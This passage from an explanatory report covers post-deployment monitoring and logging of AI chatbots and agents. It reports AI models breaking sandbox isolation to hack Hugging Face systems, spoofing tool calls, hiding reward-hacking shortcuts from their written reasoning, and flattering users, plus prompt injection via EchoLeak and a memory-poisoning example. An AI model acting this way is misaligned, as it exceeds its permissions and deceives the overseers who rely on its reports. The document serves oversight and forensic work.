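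The PRR was 3 only because version A attracted fewer complaints about everything else. In total, its users made 33 complaints per million conversations, while users of the other versions made 100. Perhaps version A was faster, or a billing fault affected everyone else. The PRR uses other complaints as a stand-in for how much people use a product, which can also make it too low. If a price rise had prompted another 20,000 complaints about version A, the PRR would have fallen to 1.5 without any change in how the chatbot talked about doctors.

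Drug-safety researchers therefore warn against reading too much into these ratios. *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) sets out guidelines for publishing such analyses. According to the guidelines, disproportionality alone cannot prove that a drug caused a harm, measure how common the harm is, or compare the risks of two drugs, and the absence of a signal does not show that a drug is safe. The paper also reports that almost 75% of published studies of this kind distort their findings in some way, for instance by overstating them.

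An AI provider can avoid the problem by keeping the right denominator. A total of 1.5 billion conversations would be no use for comparing versions, and even the count for each version can mislead if people use the versions differently. Suppose 1% of the conversations with version A concerned symptoms, compared with 2% for the other versions. Then the 40 complaints came from 6 million relevant conversations and the 60 from 18 million, so the rate for version A is twice as high after all. Metadata is enough to count conversations by version, but counting those about symptoms requires the text or a label that a program assigned before the provider deleted the text.

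### Publicity and selective reporting

Even with a good denominator, the company is counting complaints rather than harms. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to allow for differences between groups in the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. The method compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. If the share of reports is β times the share of users, and the group reports harmful events at most b times as readily as the average, its true risk is at least β / b times the average. For example, a group whose share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users, and which reports at most 25% more readily than average, has at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk.

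The value of b is hard to know. Suppose a newspaper publishes a story about version A and missed cancers, and people who have had the experience become three times as likely to complain. The 40 complaints become 120, the PRR rises to about 9, and complaints per conversation are now three times as high as for the other versions, even though the model has not changed. The complaints and conversation counts alone are not enough to tell this publicity effect from a real difference, but someone with access to the conversations could check by taking a random sample from each version.

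Complaints about AI follow publicity and strong feelings. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main forum about ChatGPT. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, people wrote about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125. More than a quarter of that week's posts expressed hatred of a version, complained about losing GPT-4o, or reported missing conversations. At least 30% of these complaints involved therapy, companionship or some other emotional tie, although such conversations make up only about 2% of ChatGPT use. Posts about programming with ChatGPT became rarer over the three years, which the researchers attribute partly to its becoming routine. People could also stop complaining about a persistent fault as they get used to it.

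In their paper on individual reporting, Dai and colleagues argue that the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o came to light partly because it suited social media, since anyone could reproduce it and the results were often funny or alarming. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but OpenAI's public response was not as decisive as its response to the flattery. Slow harms are especially hard to publicise this way because no single screenshot shows what went wrong. Users may also organise to flood a reporting system, or not know that it exists.

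### Testing again whenever new reports arrive

A company that wants to catch a problem early will test its complaints repeatedly during the year. But the false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test applies only if the data are tested once. If a company tests each month's complaints separately at the usual 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²) when nothing is wrong. If it instead retests all the complaints received so far, the risk rises more slowly because the data overlap, but a false alarm is still certain eventually if the testing continues indefinitely.

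A sequential test keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen level however often the company checks the data. Dai, Gradu and colleagues describe one version as a series of bets. Version A has 40% of the conversations, so if it is no worse than the others, at most 40% of complaints about the behaviour should concern it. The company starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after each such complaint, multiplies the stake by 1.3 if the complaint is about version A and by 0.8 if it is about another version. If version A's true share is 40%, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a stake that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore check after every complaint and raise the alarm when the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

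If version A in fact accounts for 70% of the complaints, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 26 of them. If the company monitors 100 behaviours at once, it can keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% by raising the threshold for each behaviour from 20 to 2,000. An alarm then takes about 65 complaints about any one behaviour, which is only two and a half times as many. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less strict alternative for running many monitors at once, which limits the share of alarms that are false. The paper is about AI that makes medical predictions, and it cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had any plan for monitoring after release.

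Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried their method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They fed in the reports in order of arrival and monitored 29 groups defined by age and sex. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Researchers confirmed only later that young men were the group most affected. But Dai and Gradu's team already knew which reaction to select, because doctors had published cases of myocarditis, and could use government vaccination figures as a denominator for each group.

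*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* applies sequential tests to posts about AI. A program sorted the posts into themes it had learned from earlier posts. The researchers then tested whether posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist had become more frequent. The test raised an alarm as early as 29 October 2024, about five months after OpenAI released GPT-4o and six months before the update that made it flatter users became a public scandal. The researchers chose this theme in hindsight. Posts expressing gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alarm at about the same time, and it's hard to say whether anyone in 2024 would have investigated either. An increase in posts doesn't show that more people were using ChatGPT as a therapist, or that doing so was harming them.

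The alarm also depended on rereading old posts. When the program used themes learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, the test for therapy never raised an alarm, whatever the starting date. It worked only after the program learned new themes from later posts. Checking whether a new theme is becoming more common means scoring the older posts for it too, which requires their text.

### How many conversations it takes to see a rare behaviour

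Complaints are of little use for detecting behaviour that users don't notice or don't report, so a provider also has to check the conversations themselves. If it checks n conversations and finds no cases, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 / n, which is known as the rule of three. The rule follows from the chance of finding no cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ for a behaviour that occurs at a rate p, and which falls to 5% when p is about 3 / n. A provider that finds no cases in 10,000 conversations can therefore say only that the behaviour probably occurs less than once in 3,333. In a service with ten million conversations a day, there could still be about 3,000 cases a day.

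The Poisson distribution gives the chance of finding any particular number of cases. If a provider expects to find μ cases, the chance of finding exactly k is e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!, as long as the cases occur independently. The chance of finding at least three is therefore:

P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ² / 2)

Suppose that once in every million conversations, an AI agent deletes a file the user wanted to keep. The service handles 100 million conversations a month, so there are about 100 cases a month. The provider keeps a random 1% of the conversations, and we assume for now that it recognises every case in that sample. A reviewer might dismiss a single case as a misunderstanding, so suppose it takes three cases for anyone to suspect a pattern.

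| Length of record | Expected cases in the 1% sample | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 63% | 8% |
| 3 months | 3 | 95% | 58% |
| 6 months | 6 | 99.8% | 94% |
| 12 months | 12 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the provider deletes its sample after 30 days, each monthly review has an 8% chance of finding at least three cases together, and the chance that this happens at least once in a year is about 63%. A single review of twelve months of the same sample would almost certainly find three. The longer record helps here only because it contains more conversations. A 12% sample kept for one month would also be expected to contain twelve cases, and the full month's conversations about a hundred. For a frequent enough behaviour in a model that is still running, keeping more conversations for less time therefore works just as well.

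A provider can also discard conversations without losing the cases, if someone reviews each month's sample before deletion and records what they find. This only works for problems the reviewer knows to look for, so if nobody yet thinks of deleted files as a problem, those cases are lost with the sample.

### Why most automatic flags are false

Nobody can read 100 million conversations, so a provider would have to search the full month with a classifier, a program that flags likely cases. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 real cases, and that it wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless conversations, for example because the user had asked for the deletion. Almost all of the 100 million conversations are harmless, so it wrongly flags about 10,000 of them. Of the roughly 10,090 flags, 90 are real, which is less than 1%. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer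 would need about nine working weeks to check them all.

A classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. In the Reddit study by Rowe and colleagues, two researchers checked 50 posts the filter had flagged and 50 it had rejected. The filter's precision was 70%, which is usable when about a tenth of the posts qualify, but it means the filter wrongly flagged around 3% of the other posts. In a month of 100 million conversations, a classifier with that error rate would produce about 3 million false flags and find at most 100 real cases.

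The figure for missed cases can also be misleading. Rowe and colleagues report that their filter found 97% of the relevant posts in this balanced sample. Half of the sample was posts the filter had rejected, but it rejected about nine-tenths of the whole collection. One of the 50 rejected posts in the sample was relevant. If that rate is typical, the filter found closer to 80% of all relevant posts and missed roughly 100,000. This estimate rests on a single post, so the true share could be well above or below 80%.

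A second classifier can remove many of the false flags. If it performed as well as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave 81 real cases and about one false one. In practice, both classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same conversations. If the second rejects only nine in ten of the false flags, 81 real cases remain among about 1,080, or 7.5%. A person still has to read them, and can do so only if the provider has kept the text. Ball and Dal Pan reach a similar conclusion for drug safety. One of the FDA's programs for recognising severe allergic reactions in reports scored 0.76 on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, where 1 is perfect. Ball and Dal Pan consider such programs useful for saving work but want people to check the results.

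Watching for a rise in the number of flags, without reading them, works badly for rare behaviour. A count of 10,000 false flags a month will vary by about 100 in either direction by chance, so 90 extra real ones would not stand out. If the provider knew the usual level exactly, it would need about eleven months of counts before the excess reached three times the random variation. Over those months, a shift in what people use the agent for could change the number of false flags by more than the excess.

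### How long to keep the records

To compare a model's behaviour before and after a change, an investigator also needs records from before the change. That adds a baseline period to the two delays described earlier. The investigator also needs the records to survive until the provider has imposed a deletion hold, an order to stop the routine deletion of records that an investigation may need. Together these give a minimum:

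retention period = baseline period + onset delay + recognition delay + time to impose a deletion hold

Suppose a provider releases a new version on 1 March, and investigators want two months of the old version for comparison, so they need records from 1 January. The first harm becomes visible after four months, on 1 July. It takes three more months for someone to suspect the chatbot, and another month for the company to agree on a hold and put it into effect on 1 November. By then the oldest records that the investigators need are ten months old:

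2 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 10 months

If logs were kept for six months, the EU legal minimum for some AI systems, the oldest surviving records would date from 1 May. Investigators would have lost the whole baseline and the new version's first two months, including the conversations that led to the first visible harm. If logs were kept for 30 days, they would have only October's records. Once in place, the hold prevents further deletion, so investigators can also trace harms that become visible later back to the same conversations.

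The necessary length of the baseline depends on how common the behaviour is. In the invented case of the doctors, investigators would need about 19,500 conversations about symptoms from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 4 to 6 in every 1,000 conversations, at the usual 5% significance level. A large service might collect that many in a day, but two months would be safer because people ask about different symptoms at weekends or during a flu outbreak. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations, two months of a 1% sample would be expected to contain only two cases, which is too few to establish a usual rate.

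The formula depends on the onset delay, which nobody knows for an undiscovered harm. A provider can only decide which kinds of harm it wants to be able to investigate and estimate their delays. A retention period based on the median delay would be too short for about half of such harms. The formula can also produce retention periods that no company would accept. Daughters of women who took diethylstilbestrol developed cancer about two decades later, and storing every conversation for that long would create a serious privacy problem to guard against a harm that might not exist.

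Shortening the other terms is often easier. If the company in the example could impose a hold within a day, nine months would be almost enough. If a sequential test on complaints reduced the recognition delay from three months to one, the total would fall from ten months to eight. A provider may also find the behaviour in its own logs before anyone knows about the harm. The time the logs take to yield enough cases then replaces the onset and recognition delays in the total. With the 1% sample, six months would give a 94% chance of three cases. Adding two months of baseline and one month to impose the hold makes nine months, however slowly the harm develops.

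### Clustered cases and frequent updates

These calculations treat every case as independent, but real cases tend to cluster. One person may use the agent every day in a way that makes it delete files, or one business may run it thousands of times with the same faulty instructions. Suppose the provider keeps all the conversations of 1% of its users, and each affected user has four cases in a year. The twelve expected cases then come from only three expected users. The chance of finding at least three affected users is 58%, whereas the chance of finding at least three cases was over 99.9% when the cases were assumed to be independent. Clustering has less effect on a random sample of individual conversations, but such a sample will seldom include two conversations with the same person. If all twelve cases came from one business, they would be better evidence of how that business had set up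 the agent than of how the model behaves. Investigators therefore need to count affected users and accounts as well as cases.

Complaints also cluster. People read each other's posts, and one popular complaint can prompt many more. Constant posting by a few people was not the main cause of clustering on the ChatGPT forum, where 89,346 users wrote the 137,154 posts and about half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before. The simple form of the sequential test assumes that reports arrive independently, so complaints prompted by other complaints could set off an alarm even if the model was behaving as usual.

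Frequent updates are a bigger problem because they limit the total number of cases. The twelve-month figure is based on the agent deleting files at the same rate all year. If the provider replaces the model every two months and only one version has the fault, the 1% sample will contain two expected cases, with a 32% chance of at least three. Keeping the sample for longer doesn't help, since the faulty version is no longer producing cases. To expect twelve cases, the provider would have had to keep 6% of the conversations while that version was running.

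Updates also make before-and-after comparisons harder. In the ten-month example, a provider that updated its model every two months would have released two more versions after the March one by the time the first harm appeared in July, and the person harmed might have used all three. An analyst running a sequential test can restart it with each release, as *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* allows. This makes it easier to link a change to a particular version but discards the evidence collected so far. If the analyst continues the test across releases, evidence of a fault shared by several versions accumulates, but a fault in only one of them may go unnoticed among complaints about the rest.

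## What each record must contain

Besides lasting long enough, a record must contain the details investigators need to work out why an AI agent acted as it did. Suppose a user writes "clear my Thursday", and the agent cancels a dermatology appointment that took three months to get, then reports only "Done". The request may have been ambiguous, or the agent may have followed an instruction hidden in an email, relied on an outdated note in its memory, received wrong data from the calendar, or behaved differently since a model update. Someone who has only the chat can't tell which of these happened.

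The table lists the questions an investigator would ask and the least detail that answers each of them.

| Question | Least detail that answers it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The text of the exchange and the agent's actions, in order | A category such as "calendar task" |
| Which model and settings produced it? | Exact versions of the model, system prompt and surrounding software, plus the sampling settings | The product's name |
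| What had the model been shown? | The complete prompt, including documents and memory as they stood at that moment | The user's own messages |
| What did it do outside the conversation? | Each tool call with its inputs and results, and the permissions behind it | The agent's summary of its work |
| How often did it happen? | A count of comparable tasks for each version, and text or labels that identify the cases | A pile of complaints |
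| Would it happen again? | The complete prompt and settings, a working copy of the model, and the tools' responses | The version number of a deleted model |

Two proposals go into more detail about what to record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* bases its list on the possible causes of an incident. System factors belong to the agent itself, such as its training or system prompt. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act, although Ezell and colleagues don't assume that an AI thinks like a person. In the invented case, the agent might have overlooked the word "dermatology", taken "clear" to mean "cancel" rather than "rearrange", gone ahead when it should have asked, or sent the wrong appointment number to the booking system. The wrong number would appear in the tool call, but evidence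 of a misreading would appear, if anywhere, in the prompt and the model's written reasoning.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) focus on attacks on agents in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. They describe an incident as a trajectory, the whole sequence of reasoning, tool use, memory access and messages that led to the harm. To the earlier proposal they add memory reads and writes, the chain of people and agents who passed on a task, and communication between agents. An attacker may plant an instruction many steps before the damage, so a security investigator needs to find out where it entered. Ezell and colleagues also ask for the sampling settings that would help recreate an incident, which are missing from the other paper's table of agent-specific elements. Both lists rest on expert judgement (23 experts contributed to the later one), not on experiments that removed a field to see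 whether investigators could manage without it.

### The model version as a batch number

Under drug regulators' shared international guidelines, a report of a suspected side effect needs only four things to be valid: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. These are enough for the regulator to count the report, spot duplicates and ask the reporter questions, but not to explain the reaction.

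A comparable AI report would identify the account or conversation, the person complaining, the model version and the behaviour. The AI provider can then investigate in much more detail than a drug regulator can. According to Ezell and colleagues, a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's ID, which lets the company find the stored log. If the provider has already deleted that log, it has little more than the four items to work with.

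Each record must identify the exact model version, much as a report of a suspected reaction to a biological medicine must identify the batch. Manufacturers make these medicines using living cells, and batches can differ slightly, so EU law tells national authorities to identify the batch as well as the drug's name. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for coding agents with separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered. In its example, the software requests Claude Opus 4.8 and gets a version dated 1 July 2026. Both fields are optional, however. A log with only the requested name could mix conversations from before and after an update, and nobody could then tell whether the update had changed the behaviour.

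Unlike a batch number, which covers everything in the vial, a model version leaves out much of what shapes a reply. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Like the changes behind the Claude Code complaints, this left the model unaltered, so an investigator who had only its version number might have searched the training data for the cause. A code for the whole combination of model, system prompt, default settings, filters and scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools) is therefore closer to a batch number. A provider can store each combination once and attach only its code to every conversation, which takes almost no space.

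The code is useful only if investigators can use it to find the model version and its records. Drug manufacturers keep samples of each batch to test if a problem comes up. Ezell and colleagues recommend a change log for every model version, covering the training data, the learning methods and any changes to the scaffolding. For severe incidents, they also want investigators to have access to the same model version in the same software environment. If the provider no longer has a working copy of that version, nobody can test whether it would do the same thing again.

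Such a test also requires the sampling settings. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and the software picks one at random. The temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely words. Suppose there are only two possible words, with chances of 99% and 1% at temperature 1. The less likely word's chance falls to about 0.01% at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 9% at temperature 2. An investigator who reran "clear my Thursday" at the wrong temperature could badly misjudge how often the agent cancels medical appointments.

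The random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices, helps to reproduce a particular reply. Even with the same seed, small rounding differences in the hardware can occasionally change a word, and everything after it may then differ. Running the same prompt many times and measuring how often the behaviour occurs is usually more informative. If it occurs in 6 of every 1,000 runs, an investigator needs about 500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

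### What the model was shown

The user's message can be a small part of what an agent's model receives. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs in an environment its user controls, work. When a message arrives, the software builds a system prompt from the agent's identity, relevant memories, the current session, and descriptions of the available tools and skills, then sends it to the model with the message. Whenever the model calls a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list to the model again.

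The memories and tool descriptions in a prompt may change by the next day, so nobody can reliably reconstruct the prompt from the user's message alone. If an agent that is normally instructed to "ask before cancelling anything" cancels something without asking, an investigator needs the complete prompt to tell whether the model disregarded the instruction or never received it.

Retrieved documents belong in the record because they can contain instructions. In a flaw known as EchoLeak, a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories leave out sensitive details. Ezell and colleagues could not establish from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. They would need the email,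 the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and the outputs to find out.

A web address is a poor substitute for a copy of the document, because the page may change before anyone checks it. Pustozerova and colleagues accept a version number if the source keeps its old versions, but want a full copy if it doesn't or if the agent can edit the source.

That last condition applies to an agent's memory, so they want a record of what the agent read from it and every change the agent made. Suppose a malicious web page leads the agent to save the note "user prefers video calls, cancel visits in person" in January, and the agent cancels the dermatology appointment in September. The September record would show the note in the prompt, but only the January record would show where it came from. A provider that deletes all its logs after six months would lose the January record while the agent was still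 using the note. Providers should therefore keep the record of a memory entry's origin for at least as long as the entry itself, and then long enough for someone to notice any harm it caused.

### What the agent did

For each tool call, the record needs the inputs, the response and any errors. Without the response, an investigator can't tell whether the agent chose the wrong appointment or the calendar returned the wrong one. Ezell and colleagues also ask for the tool's state before, during and after the call, such as the contents of a shopping basket. Otherwise an investigator may know that the agent pressed "buy" without knowing what it bought.

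Some action logs are too crude to interpret. The log of an agent that operates a web browser may record only that it clicked on a certain region of the page, when the investigator needs to know that it clicked the "approve" button. Pustozerova and colleagues would like software to translate such events into meaningful ones, but consider this an unsolved problem. Until then, a screenshot from just before each click would often show what the agent clicked, though screenshots take up more storage and capture more private information.

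The record of a tool call should also come from the tool or the scaffolding rather than from the agent's own text. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking skills bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review that found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

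Permissions show what the agent could do and who had allowed it. In the invented case, an investigator would need to know whether the agent had general permission to cancel appointments, whether it had to ask first, and whether the user pressed "approve" this time. Without these details, the investigator couldn't tell whether the agent exceeded its authority or had been given too much. Many organisations can't answer such questions now. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

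Pustozerova and colleagues list authentication tokens, the digital keys an agent uses to log in to services, among the things to record. A log full of working keys would attract thieves, so it is safer to store an identifier for each key, which still shows whose access the agent used.

Messages between agents matter when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the main agent rewrites the request "clear my Thursday" as "cancel all Thursday appointments" and sends that to a helper. The helper does exactly that, and an investigator who hasn't seen the message will look for the fault in the wrong agent. The number of messages can be large. According to the same review, around 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged messages that they were not supposed to share.

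Many systems also have safety filters, which score text or actions and block those above a threshold. The record should include the score, the threshold and the filter's version. If it shows only that the filter allowed a dangerous action, nobody can tell whether the action scored low or just below the threshold. A low score means the filter needs improving, while a score just below the threshold may mean only that the threshold should be lower.

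Finally, every event needs a timestamp. If the user added "but keep the dermatologist" at 9:03, it matters whether the agent cancelled the appointment at 9:02 or 9:04. The parts of an agent may run on several computers whose clocks disagree, so timestamps alone may put events in the wrong order. In Kainan and Hershman's format, a tool call and its result also share an identifier, so a reviewer can match them even if their timestamps are wrong.

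### How much space this takes

Neither proposal measures the cost of storage, and Pustozerova and colleagues regard reducing log volume as an open research problem. The text of ordinary chats takes up fairly little space. At 10 kilobytes each, ten million chats a day would come to about 37 terabytes a year, which fits on two large hard drives, not counting backups.

Agents can produce far more data, partly because the software sends the growing list of messages to the model again at every step. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 10 kilobytes. The final list is 1 megabyte, but saving the complete list at every step would take 10 + 20 + … + 1,000 kilobytes, or about 50 megabytes. Saving only what each step adds would reduce this to 1 megabyte.

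However, the smaller record can mislead investigators. One of the faults in Claude Code kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions. A log of additions would still have contained that reasoning, so an investigator would have assumed that the model could see it. To guard against this, a provider can also store a short code calculated from the complete prompt at each step, called a fingerprint. If the fingerprint of the prompt reassembled from the log doesn't match the stored one, the model received a different prompt.

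### Reasoning text as evidence

A model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought, can be useful evidence of why it did something. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used one model to read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, during programming tasks and look for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, and even GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini, could do it. A provider that discards reasoning text may therefore lose its clearest clue to why a model acted as it did.

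But training can change what a model writes about its shortcuts without stopping the shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts left out of the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the decline.

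Anyone who had searched the logs of that run for hacking words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The reasoning was still worth reading at the end, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts there. But reasoning that mentioned no shortcut had become weaker evidence of honest work. Suppose the model takes a shortcut in 10% of its tasks and never mentions one it didn't take. Among tasks whose reasoning mentions no shortcut, about 1.2% would involve one at the first rate of mention, and about 3.9% at the second. An investigator would find those cases only by examining the work itself, which is also how Google could tell that the model had left something out of its reasoning.

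Written reasoning can be misleading without any such penalty. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues, who gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose "(A)" on the next question, but their explanations gave other reasons.

Investigators may learn only later how far to trust a particular model's reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. The test did not exist when Google released the model. An investigator would want to know about this ability before relying on old logs, though it doesn't mean that the model hides anything. A provider can run a new test on an old model only if it has kept a working copy.

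Investigators can also test for causes by removing one part of the stored prompt, such as a suspicious email, and running the rest again. If the agent cancels the appointment in 60 of 1,000 runs with the email and in 1 of 1,000 without it, the email contributed to the cancellations, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. These tests need the complete prompt and the settings, which is a strong reason to prioritize them if a provider can't keep everything.

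Even a successful experiment of this kind identifies only what triggered the behaviour, not why the model responds to that trigger. When OpenAI investigated why GPT-4o had begun to flatter its users, it had its own training records but could still say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem in combination, and a log of every conversation would not have settled the question.

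### Logs that reveal tampering

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the records. A company may want to hide a mistake, and an attacker who takes over an agent may use it to erase the evidence. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable but doesn't prevent them.

It uses the same kind of fingerprint as the check on the complete prompt. SHA-256, the function that Kainan and Hershman use, turns a text of any length into a 64-character code. The same text always gives the same code, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The software calculates each log entry's fingerprint from that entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. The table shows how this might look in the invented case, with made-up codes shortened to three characters.

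| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:01, request to clear Thursday arrives | none | a91 |
| 2 | 9:02, calendar returns two appointments | a91 | c04 |
| 3 | 9:02, agent cancels the dermatology appointment | c04 | 5fe |
| 4 | 9:03, agent reports that it has finished | 5fe | 2b7 |

If someone changes "cancels" to "moves" in entry 3, its fingerprint becomes something like 81c, which doesn't match the 5fe in entry 4. Deleting entry 3 would also leave a mismatch, because entry 4 would then follow an entry with the fingerprint c04.

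Someone who controls the whole log could repair the mismatch by recalculating every later fingerprint. The software therefore regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party or publishes it. An auditor who already holds 2b7 will notice that a recalculated log ends in a different fingerprint. The outside copy also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end, which would leave the remaining chain intact. Entries added since the software last sent a fingerprint are still unprotected, so a company that sends one every hour could rewrite up to an hour of its log without being detected.

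An intact chain shows only that the entries haven't changed since the software sent the fingerprint. If the calendar returned a wrong date, the log will contain the wrong date. If an agent ran on a computer without the logging software, its actions won't be logged, and the chain will have no gap where the entries should be. Kainan and Hershman therefore want the logging software, the stored logs and the signing key kept out of the agent's reach, and would treat a missing record as a failed check. Their paper describes such a system but doesn't report on one in operation. Kainan and Hershman both work for JFrog, which sells software for managing code releases.

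Digital signatures have a similar limit. A signature can prove that the holder of a key approved the request to clear Thursday but, as Surapani and colleagues point out, it can't prove that this person understood and intended every action that followed. The user in the invented case could truthfully say they approved the request but never meant to cancel the dermatologist appointment.

A provider can delete text from a tamper-evident log and still check the links between the remaining entries. Each fingerprint depends on the previous fingerprint and not directly on the previous text, so the provider can delete the text of entry 2 as long as it keeps c04. If the deleted text was short, someone might guess it by calculating the fingerprints of many likely texts. The software can prevent this by adding random characters to each entry before calculating its fingerprint, then deleting them along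 with the text. The remaining fingerprint shows that an entry existed, and anyone who has kept a copy of the text and its random characters can use it to check whether the copy is genuine. If no copy survives, nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint.

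## Following the same user across conversations

Even a complete and unaltered record of one conversation may not show a harm that develops across several. A person may gradually come to depend on a chatbot, withdraw from other people, or build up a false belief that the chatbot keeps confirming. In an invented example, a man talks to a chatbot on many evenings over five months.

| Date | What he writes | What the chatbot does |
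|---|---|---|
| 10 January | He is too tired for a friend's birthday party | Drafts a polite apology |
| 2 February | His sister criticised him and he is upset | Sympathises and says it is fine to take some space |
| 6 March | He would rather chat here than go out tonight | Says a quiet night in can be good for him |
| 19 April | His football team has started to feel like a chore | Lists pros and cons, then drafts a message to say he is leaving |
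| 25 May | Nobody has phoned him for weeks | Sympathises and suggests joining a club |

A reviewer who read only one of these five conversations would probably pass it. A reviewer who read all five in order would see a chatbot help a man avoid a friend, a sister and a team, and suggest company only once he had none. That sequence is a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't prove that the chatbot harmed him. He may already have been depressed, or his sister may be someone he is better off avoiding.

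If the provider deletes text after 30 days, only the last of these conversations remains on 25 May, and in it the chatbot encourages him to meet people. Keeping all the text would not help if the provider removed the account codes that link the five conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that some risks emerge only across separate conversations. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about earlier warning signs. It keeps these notes for a limited time and gives them to ChatGPT when a serious danger arises. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes cover only these acute dangers, so they would not have helped the man in the example.

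### Counting messages or people

The apparent size of a problem also depends on whether a provider counts messages or people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both figures for three kinds of possible warning sign.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
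| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures for suicide measure slightly different things, because the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

Signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but in about 0.07% of users, because affected users also send many ordinary messages. These figures imply that an affected user sends about one flagged message in a week for every seven messages of any kind that the average user sends. If the average user sends 70 messages a week, an affected user sends about ten flagged ones. If that affected user also sends 70 messages in total, a reviewer who reads one at random has about a six in seven chance of seeing nothing unusual.

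The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies the percentages to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users and gets about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A weekly figure doesn't show whether these are the same people every week. The total for a year would be about 560,000 if they are, and about 29 million if they are different people each week. Seeing the same people every week would suggest lasting illness, while seeing different people would suggest brief crises or a classifier that makes many random mistakes. To find out, a provider has to link accounts from week to week, which it could do with stored labels and without the text.

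OpenAI warns that because these signs are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimates. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable because its definitions will change. Checking whether the problem had grown would therefore mean relabelling old conversations from their text.

The company also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired replies about emotional reliance by about 80%. But in the invented case, most or all of the replies might have met the company's standard, so a provider could improve greatly on this measure without reducing the number of people who become isolated.

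### Changes over weeks

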